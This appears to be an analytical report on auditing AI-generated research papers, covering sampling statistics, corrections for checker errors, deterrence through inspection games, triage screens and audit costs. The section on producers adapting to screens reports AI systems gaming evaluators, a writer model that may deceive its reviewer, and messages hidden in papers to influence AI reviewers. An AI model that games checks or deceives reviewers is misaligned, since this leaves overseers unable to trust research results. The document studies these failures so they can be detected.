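Estimating the share of flawed projects with a margin of error of five percentage points takes 385 audits in the worst case, when half the projects are flawed. At 15 hours each, they would take one person about three years. If only around 10% of projects are flawed, 139 audits are enough.

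Comparing two systems is even harder. An auditor needs about 435 projects from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flaw rates of 5% and 10%. For rates of 0.5% and 1%, Kaur puts the number at 4,670 per system.

### When the auditor makes mistakes

An auditor who misses flaws needs a larger sample. If 10% of projects are flawed and the auditor catches 78.3% of them, each audit has a 7.83% chance of finding a flaw, so the required sample rises from 29 to 37. If the auditor catches only half, it rises to 59.

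False alarms do more damage. A checker that flags 30% of sound projects would flag about nine out of 29 even if the whole batch were sound. The auditor can adjudicate each flag, or correct the total. The flagged share a includes the flawed projects that the checker catches and the sound ones that it flags by mistake:

**a = tp + f(1 − p)**

Here t is the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes in the same terms:

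**p = (a − f) / (t − f)**

Suppose the checker flags 400 of 1,000 projects. The corrected flaw rate is (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.783 − 0.30), or 21%, about half the flagged share. The 95% range is wide, from roughly 11% to 31%, partly because Luo and colleagues measured the two error rates on only 800 projects. If the false positive rate were 35% instead of 30%, the estimate would drop to 12%.

The correction becomes unstable when t and f are close (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). When Luo and colleagues' checker saw only the paper, t was 47.0% and f was 44.3%, so a change of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimate by 37 points. If t and f are equal, the formula divides by zero, and the flags carry no information about the flaw rate (*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*).

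The correction also fails when a checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations by AI agents that handle transactions. The automated check flagged no defects, but people confirmed 23. The corrected estimate was zero or less.

Error rates measured on one system's projects may not hold for another's, so a conference would need people to check some of its own projects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes narrowing the final range by adjusting the mix of cases that people label. In the example above, the uncertainty about the false positive rate matters most, so labelling additional sound projects would help most.

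### Flaws that projects share

An auditor can also divide the batch by system, topic or submitter and draw a random sample from each group, a method called stratified sampling. The overall flaw rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the batch. Suppose system A produced 800 of 1,000 projects and 5% of them are flawed, while system B produced 200 and 40% are flawed. The overall rate is 12%, which describes neither system well.

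In this example, 100 audits drawn at random from the whole batch estimate the overall rate to within 6.4 points. Auditing 64 from system A and 36 from system B instead narrows this to 5.3 points. The bigger advantage of splitting the sample is that it gives a separate estimate for each system, though precise estimates take many audits. Putting an upper bound of 10% on the flaw rate of each of ten systems takes 29 audits per system, or 290 in total, all finding no flaws.

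Projects from one system use the same prompts, models and code, so they often have the same flaws, and auditing one can reveal a lot about the others. Trehan and Chopra found six recurring problems in four attempts with one pipeline, including a tendency to declare success despite obvious failures. Suppose ten systems produced a batch of 1,000 projects, and all 50 projects from one system use a faulty evaluation script. A random sample of 29 projects has a 22% chance of missing all 50. Auditing one project from each system takes ten audits and is certain to include one that uses the script. The auditor can then search the other projects for it.

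But repeated audits of one system add less and less information about AI scientist systems in general. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

**effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

Here m is the number of projects audited per system, and ρ measures how much more alike results are within a system than between systems, from 0 if the system makes no difference to 1 if all its projects get the same result. With 25 projects per system and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the actual one.

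The audit in *ScientistOne* allows only a rough estimate of ρ because it covered just five systems. The share of papers whose method did not match the code ranged from one in 15 to 12 in 15 across those systems, which gives a ρ of about 0.35. At that value, the 75 papers provide only as much information about AI scientist systems in general as roughly 13 independent papers would. According to the formula in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the range around an estimate is then about 2.4 times as wide as it would be with 75 independent papers.

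The variance formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that if all the projects come from a single system, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between projects from the same system. If ρ is 0.35, a thousand audits of one system would reveal no more about other systems than three audits of unrelated ones. This limit doesn't apply when the auditor samples a batch at random to estimate only that batch's flaw rate.

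Audit results also become outdated. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which describes a tool for overseeing AI research systems, reports that the weaknesses reviewers found in one system's papers changed as the system produced more research. An auditor therefore has to keep sampling, especially after the model or code changes.

An auditor cannot detect some errors by examining a single project. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that several AI systems may draw on the same biased literature, support the same false hypothesis and then cite one another as independent evidence. Each paper could still match its code and logs. An auditor has to compare the sources and citations of many papers to notice the pattern.

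### Correcting automated verdicts with a few human audits

A conference can run a cheap checker on every project and have people audit a small random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine the two. For a flaw rate, the formula is

**p = A + (H − S)**

A is the share of the whole batch that the checker flags. H is the share of the sample that people find flawed, and S is the share of the same sample that the checker flags. Adding H − S to A corrects for the checker's average error.

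Suppose the checker flags 4,000 of 10,000 projects. People audit a random 100 of the 10,000 and find 18 flawed. The checker had flagged 38 of those 100, of which 14 were flawed and 24 were sound. The estimated share of flawed projects is 40% + (18% − 38%), or 20%.

The method is unbiased even if the checker is poor, but it isn't always more precise than human audits alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians already knew the method as the difference estimator, and that it does worse than human audits alone when the checker's verdicts correlate too weakly with the truth. The correlation is too weak here, because the checker disagrees with people on 28 of the 100 projects. An improved version, from *PPI++* (2023), gives the checker a weight that depends on its quality. In this example the weight is about 0.3, so the estimate becomes 18% + 0.3 × (40%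 − 38%), or 18.6%.

| Method | Estimated flaw rate | Margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human audits only | 18% | ±7.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the same 100 audits | 22% | ±18 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | ±9.6 points |
| Weighted version | 18.6% | ±7.0 points |

The poor result for Rogan–Gladen is typical. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples it is always less precise than prediction-powered inference. However, Rogan–Gladen can use error rates from an earlier study, if the checker still behaves the same way.

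The weighted version improves the margin only slightly, but even that can be worth paying for. Without the checker, it would take about 117 human audits instead of 100 to reach the same precision. At 15 hours per audit, the 17 audits saved amount to 255 hours of work, while running the checker on 10,000 projects would cost about $3,000 at the assumed $0.30 per project. A checker that caught 95% of flawed projects and flagged 5% of sound ones would make 100 human audits as informative as about 340.

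These gains depend on people auditing a random sample of projects. If they audit only projects with complete logs, the correction may be wrong for the others. The checker also has to work the same way on the sample as on the rest of the batch. The method treats human verdicts as correct, although people sometimes disagree, as the annotators in the FactReview study did.

The sample can't be too small either, because the auditor uses it to estimate the checker's weight. *PPI++* claims that its ranges always improve on those from human labels alone, but Mani and colleagues show that this holds only for large samples. For data that follow a bell curve, the checker improves the ranges only if the correlation between its verdicts and the truth is at least 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 audits and 0.10 for 100. The correlation in the example is 0.38, though the exact threshold is different for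 yes-or-no verdicts.

### Sampling as a deterrent

Random audits may also discourage people from submitting flawed projects. Game theorists study this effect with inspection games, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, trace back to work on arms control in the 1960s. In the version that Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, analyse, breaking a rule stops paying off once the chance of inspection exceeds the gain divided by the penalty. That version assumes inspectors catch every violation they inspect. Since auditors miss some flaws, the condition for deterrence becomes

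**audit probability × detection rate × penalty > gain from a flawed project**

Suppose an accepted paper is worth one unit to the submitter, and the penalty for being caught, perhaps a long ban, is a loss of ten. With a detection rate of 78.3%, the conference has to audit at least 12.8% of projects to deter cheating. For 1,000 submissions, that means 128 audits, or 1,920 hours at 15 hours each. The number of audits needed grows in proportion to submissions, unlike the sample size for estimating a flaw rate.

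If the only penalty is losing the paper, the penalty equals the gain, and no audit rate is high enough to deter submitters unless detection is perfect. Rejection also wastes the author's work, which is a deterrent when the paper took months to write, but a submitter who can generate another for a few dollars loses almost nothing.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) models a conference where careful audits decide acceptance but carry no further penalty. Authors choose between exploratory research and easier work designed to please reviewers. With the paper's illustrative values, the conference has to audit more than 75% of submissions to make exploratory research the better strategy for authors when all other reviewing is superficial. If authors who write to please reviewers can submit twice as many papers, theirs is the better strategy even when every review is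 careful.

False alarms weaken deterrence because honest submitters are punished too. If the conference punished every flag without adjudication, the deterrent effect would be proportional to the difference between the true and false positive rates. The required audit probability in the example would rise from 12.8% to 20.7%, and an honest submitter would expect to lose 0.62 units per project. The cost of deterrence therefore includes adjudicating flags before imposing penalties.

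Auditors also need a reason to keep auditing. In the standard inspection game, they inspect only if they expect to catch enough violations to justify the effort. The violation rate then settles at the effort of one inspection divided by the value of catching one violation. If an audit takes 15 hours and a conference considers catching a flawed project worth 150 hours of work, the rate settles at 10%. A higher penalty reduces the number of audits but doesn't change this rate.

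A conference can discourage rule-breaking by publicly committing to a fixed rate of random audits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a model in which such a commitment makes people obey the rules as long as the inspector has inspections left. Submitters therefore shouldn't be able to tell when the audit budget has run out.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) cites a result that inspectors should concentrate on a few randomly chosen cases when they find little in the first hours of an inspection and more in later hours. Code audits probably fit this description, since human-only teams in the study by Brodeur and colleagues took an average of 147 minutes to find a first major error. If so, a few complete audits would deter more than many short ones.

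Deterrence also depends on knowing who the submitter is. Someone who can open a new account after a ban faces a penalty no greater than the cost of the account. Even with reliable identities, a fixed penalty deters less as a submitter's output grows. If a conference audits 5% of projects, a submitter with 20 flawed ones has a 55% chance of being caught. To deter that submitter, a single ban would have to be worse than losing 36 accepted papers, compared with about 26 for a submitter with one flawed project. Withdrawing all of a submitter's papers after one confirmed violation would make the penalty grow with output.

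The conference must also be able to prove the violation, which often takes the project's code and logs. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both for AI-generated research. The conference may also have to show that the submitter knew about the flaw, because the AI system may have introduced it without mentioning it in the paper.

Submitters can't choose to avoid a flaw they don't know about, but the risk of a penalty may still encourage them to check for one. At a flaw rate of 10% and the audit rate of 12.8%, the expected penalty per project is a tenth of what an accepted paper is worth. If acceptance is worth $1,000 to the submitter and repairs are cheap, a check that catches 78.3% of flaws is worth up to $78. That would cover an automated trace audit at $20 to $60, but not 15 hours of human work.

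## Using cheap checks to choose which projects get a full audit

Random sampling shows how common flaws are but leaves most flawed projects unidentified. To find them, an auditor can use triage, running a cheap check on every project and fully auditing only those the check flags.

### From cheap to expensive checks

The table lists five checks in order of cost. The costs are rough, and the human times are assumptions.

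| Check | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do the files exist, and do the references resolve? | Cents | Any error in a complete set of files |
| Do the reported numbers match the result files? | Cents | Errors that are also in the files |
| Does a model reading the code and logs find a problem? | $0.30–1.53 | About a fifth of flawed projects |
| Does a rerun give the same result? | From $0.45 per table to $192 per paper | Code that differs from the paper |
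| Does a person confirm the problem? | From 15 minutes per flag to 15 hours per project | Flaws that left no trace in the records |

Scripts can check files, references and numbers. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* lists such checks, including whether every file path in a report exists and whether every cited paper is among the sources the system collected. When a check like this finds a fault, the result can be very reliable. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the script that compared numbers with their sources flagged none of the 74 sound reports. A conference could therefore return a project that fails such a check without auditing it further. Passing is much weaker evidence that a project is sound, since the files may contain the same error as the paper.

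CrossAudit, the auditing software in that study, blocks the work when a script finds a fault, even if a model finds none. If only a model finds a fault, a setting determines whether CrossAudit blocks the work or refers it to a person for a decision.

Scripts and models also miss different things. Another part of the study used 140 data tables with a deliberate fault and 140 without one. A script based on the tables' documentation caught 92 of the faulty tables, a model caught 65, and together they caught 112, with false alarms on only four sound tables. The model never caught duplicated rows or shuffled values, but it did catch an impossible value that the script missed, a mean radius of 1.6 for three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres.

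Rerunning the code costs more than having a model read it, yet a failed rerun is a poor way to pick out flawed projects. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the reported numbers failed to reproduce in 20 of the 28 repositories where report and code disagreed, but also in 43 of the 68 where they agreed. In the STAI-X audit by Dong and colleagues, reruns similarly failed for 17 of the 20 tables and figures that needed action from the authors, and for 68 of the 113 that did not. Reruns are therefore more useful within a full audit, where someone can find out why they failed.

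*Position* (2026), a paper on making research easier to verify, suggests a similar division of labour. Software would report whether the code matches the paper, and human reviewers would concentrate on the problems it flags. The software would have to keep submitters' private code from leaking through requests to a language model.

### ARIS, an audit in three stages

ARIS, the research system that Yang and colleagues built, audits its own projects in three stages. In the first, a reviewer model reads the evaluation code and result files and looks for five problems:

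- The "correct" answers come from a model's output instead of the dataset.
- The score is divided by a number based on the model's own predictions.
- A reported number is missing from the output files.
- The paper describes a metric that the code defines but never computes.
- A conclusion goes beyond the datasets or settings tested.

The second stage judges whether the results support each claim. If the first stage found a serious problem, the affected claims cannot count as fully supported until someone resolves it. The third stage checks the manuscript against the verdicts and the raw files. It also looks for papers that report just the best of several runs, which it can find only if the files include the other runs.

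The audit is advisory, so a bad verdict does not stop ARIS from finishing the paper. A conference could use the verdicts to choose which projects to audit fully, such as every project with an invalidated claim, but it would be relying on a check that the submitter ran.

Little evidence exists on how well the audit works. Yang and colleagues describe one overnight run of about eight hours, in which ARIS revised a paper four times, ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims. The reviewer model's score for the paper rose from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10. They do not generalise from this run, and it gives no true-positive or false-positive rate for the audit. They outline a test on at least 12 paper drafts that would measure both rates, but leave it to future work.

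By default, ARIS uses a reviewer from a different model family than the one that wrote the project. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* offers some indirect support for this choice. After eight readings of each scientific program, a model from another company had flagged 72.8% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones, while the model that wrote the programs had flagged 25.9% and 18.0%. The two models also differed in ability and settings, so the gap may not be due to their coming from different companies.

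### What a screen finds in 1,000 projects

The best available rates for screening AI-generated projects come from Luo and colleagues. With access to the code and logs, their checker caught 78.3% of flawed projects and flagged 30.0% of sound ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 projects, assuming that a full audit takes 15 hours and finds every flaw.

| | 20% flawed | 5% flawed |
|---|---|---|
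| Flawed projects flagged | 157 | 39 |
| Sound projects flagged | 240 | 285 |
| All projects flagged | 397 | 324 |
| Flawed projects missed | 43 | 11 |
| Share of flags that are right | 39% | 12% |
| Audit hours per flawed project found | 38 | 124 |
| The same without triage | 75 | 300 |

When the share of flawed projects falls by three quarters, the number of flags falls by less than a fifth, because most flags are false alarms. A conference using this screen would therefore save little audit time if its submissions improved.

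Triage roughly halves the hours needed to find one flawed project when 20% of projects are flawed, and saves a slightly larger share when 5% are. The screen flags flawed projects 2.6 times as often as sound ones (78.3% versus 30.0%), so auditing flagged projects can never find flawed ones at more than 2.6 times the rate of auditing projects at random.

### Running all four checks

These figures treat the checker as a single test with average error rates. An auditor who doesn't know which flaw to expect has to run all four of the separate checks, whose false positive rates are 42%, 22%, 29% and 27%. If their errors are independent, the chance that a sound project gets at least one flag is

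**1 − (0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73) = 0.77**

A project with one of the four flaws would get at least one flag about 93% of the time, partly because the other three checks might flag it by mistake. If 200 of 1,000 projects each have one flaw, and the four types are equally common, the checks would flag 186 of the flawed projects and 612 sound ones. The conference would still have to audit 798 projects, and only 23% of them would be flawed, compared with about 20% in a random sample.

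The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model reads the same files for every check. The share of sound projects flagged would range from 42%, the false-alarm rate of the worst single check, if the false alarms overlapped as much as possible, to 100% if they overlapped as little as possible. Luo and colleagues tested each check on a different set of projects, so their results do not show how much the false alarms overlap.

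Repeated readings in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* suggest that the overlap in false alarms between checks could be large. One reading flagged 19.8% of the correct scientific programs. If the errors had been independent, eight readings would have flagged 83% of them at least once, but they flagged only 36.0%. Four checks for different flaws probably share fewer false alarms than eight readings with the same instructions.

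A test on real AI-generated projects had a much worse result. Shen and colleagues adapted the audit by Luo and colleagues to a newer model, GPT-5.4, and counted a repository as flagged if the audit reported at least one problem. Their published accuracy and recall imply that it flagged all 28 flawed repositories and 66 of the 68 sound ones. Some of those 66 flags may have been right, since the test counted only disagreements between report and code as flaws. Still, using this version as a screen would have avoided only 2 of the 96 full audits.

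Shen and colleagues' own system did better. Its check without a rerun caught 23 of the 28 flawed repositories (82.1%) and flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones (23.5%). All the repositories came from one research system, so these rates may not hold for other research systems.

### When triage saves money

Let c be the cost of the cheap check, C the cost of a full audit, and s the share of projects that the check flags. Triage costs less than auditing everything if

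**c + sC < C**

If 20% of projects are flawed, the average rates from Luo and colleagues give s = 0.397, so the cheap check can cost up to 60% of a full audit, or $12 if a full audit costs $20. A model reading costs $0.30, well below that limit.

But the conference also has to accept that triage misses 21.7% of the flawed projects. It could get the same result with no check at all by auditing a random 78.3% of submissions. Triage is worth its cost only if it is cheaper than that, which requires c + sC < tC, where t is the true positive rate. With f for the false positive rate and p for the share of flawed projects, this becomes

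**c < (1 − p)(t − f)C**

The table gives the highest cost at which each screen is still worthwhile if 20% of projects are flawed.

| Screen | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Highest worthwhile cost, as share of a full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static check (Shen and colleagues) | 82.1% | 23.5% | 47% |
| Average check with code and logs (Luo and colleagues) | 78.3% | 30.0% | 39% |
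| All four checks, if errors are independent | 93% | 77% | 13% |
| Failed rerun (Shen and colleagues) | 71.4% | 63.2% | 7% |
| Average check of the paper alone (Luo and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.3% | 2% |

If a full audit takes 15 hours, a rerun used only as a screen must take less than one hour of human time to be worthwhile. Rerunning one set of results takes an estimated 3.7 hours, so it would take more time than it saved. Running all four checks at $0.30 each would cost about $1.20. That is below the $2.60 limit for a $20 audit, but it would save only $1.40 per project.

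### Thresholds and votes

An auditor can reduce the workload by flagging only projects with strong evidence against them, but will miss more flaws. Where the auditor sets that threshold can affect the results more than which model does the checking. In one test on short general-purpose programs, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each program eight times. When only findings serious enough to block the program counted, the model caught 3.6% of the defective programs and flagged 3.3% of the correct ones. When every finding counted, it caught 59.1% and flagged 34.0%. At those rates, if 20% of 1,000 projects were flawed, an auditor would flag about 34 projects by counting only blocking findings and 390 by counting every finding.

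Clearer instructions can reduce false alarms more than they reduce the detection of real flaws. In the study's test on scientific code, each program solved one step of a larger problem, but the instructions described the whole problem. The auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a program did not solve the whole problem. With instructions that named the step, the rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%.

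A majority vote among several judgments is another way to set a threshold. If five judges had the average rates from Luo and colleagues and made independent errors, a majority would flag 93% of flawed projects and 16% of sound ones, both better than a single judge's rates. Judges that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

A majority vote also misses any flaw that most judges overlook. If each of five independent judges has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, at least one will notice it 83% of the time, but a majority will do so only 16% of the time.

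In the *ScientistOne* audit, the majority vote cleared two papers with scores inflated by rearranged table columns. Two of the five judges had flagged DeepScientist's paper, and one had flagged ScientistOne's. Rerunning DeepScientist's program did not reveal the rearrangement either.

Flagging every paper that received at least one vote would have caught both violations. In the three systems with no violations under the majority rule, the one-vote rule would have flagged five of 45 papers. If a person needed 15 minutes to check each flagged paper, finding the two violations would have taken 75 minutes. One vote can be enough to justify a short human check, but a 15-hour audit may need a stricter rule.

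### Auditing projects that pass the screen

If the conference audits only flagged projects, it will never find the flaws that the screen missed, and the screen will appear to catch everything. The conference therefore also needs to audit a random sample of unflagged projects.

In the example where 20% of projects are flawed, 603 projects pass the screen, and 43 of them are flawed. Suppose auditors check a random 60 of the 603 and find four flawed. At that rate, they would estimate that the screen missed about 40 flawed projects. Since it caught 157, its estimated true positive rate is about 80%.

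The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only four cases. The 95% range for the number of missed projects runs from about 11 to 98, so the true positive rate could be anywhere from 62% to 93%. The 60 audits take 900 hours, which adds 15% to the time spent auditing the flagged projects. Despite the imprecision, they can show when a screen performs much worse than its published rates suggest.

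Auditors can check borderline projects at a higher rate than others, as long as they weight the results by group size. Suppose 100 of the 603 projects received one or two votes out of five, and the other 503 received none. Auditors check 30 from each group and find six flawed projects in the borderline group and one in the other. Scaling each result to its full group gives estimates of 20 and 17 flawed projects, or 37 in total. Treating all 60 as one random sample would give 70, nearly twice as many.

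### When producers adapt to the screen

Developers who know how a screen works can adjust their systems to pass it, either by fixing flaws or by hiding them. A submitter with a copy of the checker could generate new versions of a flawed project until one passes. If each version had an independent 21.7% chance of passing, at least one of five would pass 71% of the time.

Some systems already find ways around fixed checks without anyone asking them to. *ScientistOne* varied how many versions of a program its system could test against the official evaluator. On the task with the table columns, an auditor flagged almost none of the solutions for gaming the score when the system had 100 attempts, about 50% when it had 200, and about 70% when it had 500. These were single runs, but they suggest that a system might also game an audit if it used the verdict as its target. Yang and colleagues also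 warn that the model writing a paper in ARIS may try to deceive the reviewer to get a better score.

Other attacks don't require changing the research. Dong and colleagues cite a test of an AI assistant for conference checklists in which rewriting the explanations improved the evaluations of unchanged manuscripts. Luo and colleagues warn that their own checks may fail against deliberate deception, and mention researchers who hid messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers.

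Results from flagged projects cannot show whether producers are fixing flaws or hiding them. The table compares two possible outcomes for the batch that began with 200 flawed projects, of which the screen caught 157. In one, producers fix about half the flaws. In the other, they fix none but learn to hide them, so the screen catches only 40% of flawed projects.

| | Producers fix flaws | Producers hide flaws |
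|---|---|---|
| Flawed projects | 102 | 200 |
| Flawed projects flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Sound projects flagged | 269 | 240 |
| Flawed projects missed | 22 | 120 |
| Flawed share of unflagged projects | 3.4% | 17.6% |

Whether producers fix the flaws or hide them, auditors confirm 80 flaws instead of 157, and the research appears to have improved. A random audit of 60 unflagged projects would find about two flawed ones if producers had fixed the flaws, and about 11 if they had hidden them. For the audit to distinguish these cases, the conference has to draw the sample after submission and use a full audit that does more than repeat the screen.

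## Whether audits can keep pace with mass generation

A recent AI scientist system can produce a paper for about $140. At $100 an hour, that would pay an expert auditor for less than an hour and a half. The number of papers can therefore grow much faster than the number of people able to audit them.

### What a generated paper costs

Beel and colleagues report that the first version of The AI Scientist cost $6 to $15 per paper, though five of the 12 experiments it proposed failed because of coding errors. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports that co-developer Jeff Clune estimates about $140 and 15 hours per paper for the later version. His team submitted three of its papers to a workshop that accepts about 70% of submissions, and one was accepted. At one acceptance per three papers, a submitter would spend about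 $420 on generation for each accepted paper.

Larger projects cost more. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that Kirgis and colleagues gave two agents $3,000 each, and that the agents spent $1,130 and $1,235 on model calls. Expert reviewers rejected both papers. The price of a paper has therefore risen from system to system, probably because newer systems attempt more, though comparable work may have become cheaper.

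### How many papers auditors face

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, and reached 30,709 in 2026. Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) notes that AAAI, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Most of these papers are probably not machine-generated, though conferences usually lack reliable tools to tell.

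Some batches of papers are entirely machine-generated. FARS produced 166 in one deployment. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes Project APE. Between January and April 2026, the project's AI system wrote 1,000 economics papers on the effects of government policies. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott could not afford the skilled labour to review every paper.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026. Auditors can check proofs differently from experiments, because software can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, while no comparable program can establish that an experiment's log is complete. In *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*, Singal describes a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that an Anthropic researcher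 released in November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines long, but anyone could check it by running the code for some hours. A day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared full confidence in it. People still have to confirm that a formal statement matches the claimed result.

### The capacity equation

The share of projects that auditors can cover is

**audit coverage = auditor hours available / (projects × hours per project)**

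A conference with 8,000 hours for auditing can audit 1,000 projects at eight hours each. That covers 10% of a batch of 10,000 projects but 1% of a batch of 100,000. To cover 10% of the larger batch, the conference needs ten times the hours or audits that take a tenth of the time.

People who write papers could also audit them. The AAAI submissions had 75,000 authors, and the conference assembled a programme committee of 28,000. At eight hours per submission, auditing them all would take about 232,000 hours, or a little over eight hours per committee member. One person who generates 1,000 papers for $140,000 adds 8,000 hours of auditing work but at most one auditor.

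### Four ways to audit 10,000 projects

Suppose 2,000 projects in a batch of 10,000 are flawed. Assume also that a full human audit takes eight hours and that adjudicating a flagged project takes two. Both times are assumptions because nobody has timed either task on AI-generated projects. Eight hours is close to the seven estimated for reading the code and rerunning the main results, and about half the 15 estimated for a full trace. Two hours would be enough to settle eight flags at 15 minutes each.

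The other values come from earlier audits. An automated audit uses 25.13 million tokens, the average in the repeat audits by Dong and colleagues, and costs $15 to $55 per project. The checker that Luo and colleagues tested would flag 39.7% of this batch. For an audit of core claims only, a person reruns the main result, which takes an estimated 3.7 hours. The random sample consists of 385 full audits. The calculation assumes that human time costs $100 an hour and that people never make a mistake about the flaws they look for.

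| Policy | Human hours | Tokens | Cost | Flawed projects identified | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full human audit of every project | 80,000 | – | $8 million | Up to 2,000 | Flaws that left no trace in the records |
| Automated audit of every project, human adjudication of flags | 7,900 | 251 billion | $0.9–1.3 million | Up to 1,566 | Which unflagged projects are flawed |
| Core claims only, checked by people | 37,000 | – | $3.7 million | Not measured | Errors in other claims, and in code that gives the reported result |
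| Random sample of 385 | 3,080 | – | $0.3 million | About 77 | Which of the other 9,615 are flawed |

If 10,000 projects arrived every month, full human audits would require about 530 full-time auditors. Reviewing the flags from automated audits would require about 53. Both approaches would cover every project, but the automated audits would miss 434 flawed projects among the 6,034 they did not flag. Checking a random 60 of the unflagged projects by hand would take 480 hours and give a rough estimate of how many flawed ones had been missed.

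The row for automated audits combines results from two systems. The token count comes from agents that ran code and examined each table and figure, while the flag rate comes from a single model that read the paper, code and logs. The agents might catch more flaws or raise fewer false alarms, but Dong and colleagues did not measure either rate.

Agents could also check only core claims. Checking one table or figure per project would take about 64 billion tokens, a quarter of what full automated audits would use, plus the time to decide whether each flagged problem is real. The random sample is the cheapest option and would measure the flaw rate to within about four percentage points.

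All four policies assume that every project comes with its code, data and logs. Shen and colleagues had to exclude 49% of the repositories they examined because something was missing. At that rate, auditors could not fully check about 4,900 of the 10,000 projects, however many hours they had.

Generating the batch at $140 per paper would cost $1.4 million. Full human audits would cost almost six times that, while automated audits with adjudication would cost about as much as generation or slightly less. If each paper cost only $15 to generate, even the automated audits with adjudication would cost six to nine times as much as generation.

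The automated policy would add modestly to the work of a conference that already reviews every paper. At the same rates, the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026 would require about 24,000 hours of adjudication, about 13% of the estimated 184,000 hours that reviewers spend on them. Full human audits would take more hours than the reviewing does.

### Which assumption matters most

Under the automated policy, human hours equal the number of projects times the share flagged times the hours needed to settle each flagged project. The table varies the share flagged and the hours per flagged project for 10,000 projects. The 80% row is roughly the share that Luo and colleagues' four separate checks would flag together if the checks' errors were independent.

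| Share flagged | 15 minutes each | 2 hours each | 8 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 39.7% | 990 | 7,900 | 31,700 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |

Doubling either the share flagged or the adjudication time doubles the hours, but the adjudication time is much more uncertain. It could plausibly range from 15 minutes, for a number that doesn't match its file, to eight hours, if every flag leads to a full audit. That is a 32-fold range, compared with an eightfold range for the share flagged. Timing a few dozen adjudications would therefore improve the estimate more than measuring flag rates again.

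To reduce the number of flags, auditors need a checker that raises fewer false alarms. If the false positive rate fell from 30% to 5%, adjudication would take 3,900 hours instead of 7,900. Improving the audited research itself would help much less, because most flags are false alarms.

### What cheaper models change

Token prices vary so much between models that a token total alone is a poor guide to cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists input prices of $15 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both older models. If 98% of the 251 billion tokens are input and none are cached, they would cost about $4.1 million with Opus and $27,000 with Flash.

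Google reported that its agents used 2.6 billion tokens, at a cost of $916.92, to write an operating system. In *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues credit the company for disclosing both figures, which work out to $0.35 per million tokens. At that rate, the whole batch of audits would cost about $89,000.

A cheap model is useful for auditing only if it still finds the errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tracked how much it costs to detect a given share of errors in economics papers. Over about a year, the lowest price for catching half of them fell roughly 90-fold. The best models' detection rate also rose from around 30% in early 2025 to 99% in July 2026.

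The 99% applies to papers with a single error for the checker to find. Detection got worse when papers contained several errors, as real AI-generated papers often do. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, a reprint from The Economist, reports that an AI checker found errors in all 1,000 APE papers and at least one severe error in 842 of them.

The cost of human adjudication does not fall as fast as the cost of tokens. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the models' confidence scores are too unreliable to use for deciding when a person can skip the review. If token costs fell 90-fold, the model cost of one audit would drop from $15–55 to less than $1. The average human cost would stay at $79 per project, so the total would fall only from $94–134 to about $80.

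Deciding whether a check or the paper is right takes time, partly because the checker may be wrong. The Hindustan Times article describes a study by Benjamin Kohler and colleagues in which AI tried to reproduce 48 social science papers from their data and a description of the method. When the results differed from the published ones, the cause was a problem with the AI's work about as often as a problem with the paper, though problems with the papers made up a larger share as the models improved.

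Some errors also need a person to find them. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) presents experiments by the economist Alexis Akira Toda, who gave several models four published theory papers that he knew contained an error. No model found a true error without substantial human guidance. The errors were in mathematical arguments, so models may do better with code and logs.

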